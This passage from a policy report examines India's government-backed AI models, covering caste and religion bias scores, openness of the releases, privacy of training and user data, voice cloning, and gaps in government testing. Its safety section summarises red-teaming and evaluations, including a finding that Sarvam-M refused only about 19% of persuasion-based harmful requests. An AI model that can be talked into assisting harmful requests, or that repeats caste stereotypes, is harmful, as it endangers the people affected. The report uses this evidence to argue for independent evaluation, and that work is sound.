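### Are locally trained models less biased?

Supporters of sovereign AI often argue that models trained on Indian data will be fairer to Indians. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) lists reducing bias among the aims of the IndiaAI Mission's investment. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar et al., 2025) makes a similar argument for BharatGen's first language model. It describes building diversity into the original training, instead of correcting the model later, as a blueprint for "equitable foundation modeling".

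Foreign developers may pay less attention to caste because it is less familiar to them, and there is some evidence for this. In *IndiCASA* (2025), most of the models tested had lower (better) bias scores for religion than for other categories. For example, a small Gemma 3 model scored 12 for religion and 17 for caste. *IndiCASA* suggested that developers work harder on religion because it is sensitive worldwide.

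More text in Indian languages could also improve models' reading comprehension. Tomar and colleagues found that models were generally less accurate in Indian languages than in English, and suggested that models with weaker comprehension rely more on stereotypes. If so, some biased answers result from poor comprehension, and improving models' Hindi would reduce them.

The opposing argument is that Indian text contains Indian prejudice. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models, including IndicBERT and MuRIL, which were designed for Indian languages, on stereotypes about groups in the state of Goa. The test used pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they described. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence about half the time. In the English test on caste, all five models preferred it more often, between 53.5% and 67.3% of the time, although the result was statistically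 significant for only three of them. *AmchiBias* attributes this to the caste hierarchy reflected in Indian web text.

The result was different in Konkani, Goa's official language. MuRIL and two versions of IndicBERT scored between 43.6% and 51.5% on caste, so they showed little or no preference for the stereotype. The models had probably learned too little Konkani to pick up its stereotypes, though Konkani text could also be less prejudiced. If the models had learned too little, training them on more Konkani text could make them both more fluent and more biased.

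Sarvam's results don't settle the argument. Sarvam-1 was smaller than the foreign models it was tested against, so its poor scores may have little to do with Indian data. Sarvam-M did better, but Sarvam adapted it from a French model, Mistral Small, so its scores are not evidence for training from scratch in India. BharatGen did train Param2 from scratch, but on far more English than Indian-language text.

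A fair test would compare two models of the same size and design, one trained mostly on Indian text and the other on foreign text. Until someone runs that test, the opposing argument about the data is more convincing, because a model trained on a society's writing will learn that society's prejudices unless someone intervenes. But Indian developers are probably better able to correct those prejudices, because they are more likely to know, for instance, that a surname can reveal someone's caste.

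### How open are the models?

The twelve startups have been fairly open about some of their models. The table covers those whose release terms are easiest to compare. A dash means the information is not in the launch reports, although the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Weights | Licence | Technical description | Training data | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Published | Allows commercial use | Detailed announcement | Types of data and total number of tokens | Safety training described, but no scores at launch |
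| BharatGen's Param2 | Published | Bars commercial use | Model page | Number of tokens for each type of data | BharatGen said it needed more safety checks |
| Soket's EKA-1 | Described as open | – | Brief official statement | – | – |
| Zenteiq's Dhīr 2B and 5B | Access possible through AIKosh | – | Brief official statement | – | – |

The official wording on EKA-1 and Dhīr doesn't make clear whether the weights were already available or the government planned to publish them. According to IANS, the government said that researchers and the public "can" get access to such models through platforms like AIKosh. It is even harder to establish what Gnani, Avataar and Chariot have disclosed about their speech and video models.

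Sarvam and BharatGen were open in different ways. A bank choosing between their models would care more about Sarvam's licence, while a researcher studying bias would learn more from BharatGen's breakdown of its training data.

Open weights help with the other principles, because outsiders can test a model without the developer's permission. *Inspect India Evals*, for example, ran a compressed copy of Sarvam-M on a single GPU. Outsiders could run the same tests on Sarvam 30B or Param2.

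Outsiders learn less from the figures on training data, because a token count does not show which websites or books a developer used, so an author cannot tell whether their work was included. The committee's definition of transparency refers to information that people can understand. By that definition, Sarvam and BharatGen have met part of Modi's request, but there is less evidence for the others.

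### Personal data in training

Privacy is the principle with the least evidence. Sarvam AI wrote in its announcement that it curated its training data in-house, but did not mention removing names, phone numbers or medical details. It may well have done so, as many developers do.

BharatGen's more detailed figures don't answer this question either, because they break down the text by language and type but don't show how much personal information it contained.

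Open weights make mistakes harder to correct. If a model has memorised someone's address, its developer can block the answer or replace the model on its own servers, but it cannot change copies that other people have already downloaded. Developers who want to release weights and protect privacy therefore need to remove personal data before training.

Some Indian speech data is collected with better consent. Shaastra reports that companies such as Karya and Megdap recruit freelancers to record themselves speaking their local dialects, then supply transcribed recordings to developers including Sarvam. The freelancers at least know they are being recorded, unlike people whose blogs are copied by a program. It still matters whether they knew that a company might use the recordings to train commercial models, and whether they could withdraw consent later.

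### Users' data

Developers also handle the information that people give to their products. Users of Indus can upload PDFs and images and ask questions about them, according to Business Today (2026). These files could include bank statements, medical reports or identity documents, so it matters how long Sarvam keeps them, who can read them and whether it uses them for training. Nobody can determine this from the published weights of the 105B model, because it depends on how the company runs the service.

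Gnani emphasises location, and Madgula reports that the company hosts all its models and datasets in India. Local hosting makes it easier for Indian courts and regulators to reach the data, but it does not guarantee privacy, because a company can keep a customer's recordings in Bengaluru and still use them for a purpose the customer never agreed to.

Zenteiq makes a stronger claim. Its founder, Sashikumaar Ganesan, told IANS that running the Dhīr models on a phone keeps users' data on their devices and improves privacy. This is basically right for the data that users enter. The phone stores the model and runs it on its own processor, so Zenteiq does not need to receive the user's document or the model's answer.

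However, the claim has limits:

- **The app:** a phone app can run the model locally and still send a record of each question to its developer when the phone goes back online.
- **The device:** anyone who steals or hacks the phone may be able to read the documents on it.
- **The server:** Ganesan said that Dhīr can also run on GPUs and other chips. If a ministry ran it on a central server, its users would have to send their data there.
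- **The training data:** running a model on a phone does nothing for people whose personal information the developer used to train it.

An outside expert could check the first point by recording what the app sends over the internet. Without that check, the design allows privacy but does not guarantee it.

### Refusing harmful requests

Ethics covers much more than safety, but researchers have tested safety most. Sarvam AI said it wrote an internal specification of how its models should behave, drawing on public documents from leading foreign developers. It collected examples of both general and India-specific risks, and used automated red-teaming, in which software searches for requests that make a model misbehave. It then trained the models on safe answers to those requests.

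This is a sensible method, but Sarvam AI's benchmark tables cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, not safety or bias. Readers can compare its 105B model with GPT-OSS-120B on competition mathematics, but not on how often each assists with fraud. If Sarvam also published its internal specification, outsiders could tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or followed company policy.

The independent evidence again concerns Sarvam-M. *Inspect India Evals* tested it on direct harmful requests in several languages and on questions about India's digital public services. To do well on the public services questions, a model had to refuse to help someone cheat Aadhaar, the biometric identity system, but still explain to a citizen how to enrol. Testing both is useful because a model that refused every question about Aadhaar would be safe but would not help people use the service.

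Sarvam-M gave the right response to all five questions in both tests. It also resisted four of five attempts to talk it into misbehaving over several messages. A perfect score on five questions is weak evidence, because a model that behaved well 70% of the time would still have about a one in six chance of getting one. All five models had perfect scores on the direct requests, so that test could not show which was safest.

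*IndicSafeEval* (2026), a larger study, found that Sarvam-M safely refused only about 19% of harmful requests in four Indian languages when the requests used persuasion. This result deserves more weight than the perfect scores, though it too may not apply to Sarvam's newer models, which had different safety training.

Other developers could use similar tests. *IndicSafe* (2026) had native speakers translate safety questions into 12 South Asian languages, keeping the intended meaning rather than translating word for word. This method would suit EKA-1 and Param2, which both cover all 22 scheduled languages and could easily be safer in some than in others.

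### Voice cloning and politics

Voice models also raise ethical concerns. According to Madgula, Gnani's Vachana can copy a person's voice from less than ten seconds of audio and make it speak 12 Indian languages. A teacher could use it to offer the same lesson in Hindi and Tamil, but a criminal could use it to imitate someone's son in a voice message asking for money. India's rules on labelling realistic AI-generated audio help when users are honest, but a fraudster is unlikely to add a label. Gnani can reduce the risk by verifying the speaker's consent before cloning a voice.

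None of these studies measured how the models answer contested questions about Indian politics. The closest was a set of questions in *Inspect India Evals* on the constitution, history, health, farming and state government. Sarvam-M scored 60%, twice the next best model's score, but each model answered only five questions. The questions also tested factual knowledge, so a model could score well and still favour one party.

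This gap matters because the government funds the developers and expected to own part of Sarvam. That doesn't mean their models favour the government, but researchers could find out fairly easily by asking the models the same questions about politicians from different parties, in several languages, and comparing the answers with those of foreign models.

### Has the government checked?

The government has two programmes that could test the models. The first is the IndiaAI Mission's 13 responsible-AI projects, in which universities and other organisations are developing tools for tasks such as reducing bias, protecting privacy, making models forget data and detecting deepfakes. These projects mostly create methods that developers could use, and do not inspect particular models.

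The second is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced on January 30, 2025, the day he opened the competition for foundation models. It works through a network of research and academic institutions. It is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model.

Neither the 13 projects nor the institute appears to have published an evaluation of any of the twelve startups' models. *Inspect India Evals* comes closest to a government test because of its link to MeitY, but it is a research paper rather than an official audit, and it tested a model that Sarvam built outside the Mission.

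Cost doesn't justify the lack of testing. The full version of *Inspect India Evals* has more than 825 questions, and its software is free. MeitY could run it on Sarvam 30B and Param2 using a tiny fraction of the GPU time it gave their developers for training. It could then publish the results on AIKosh next to the models.
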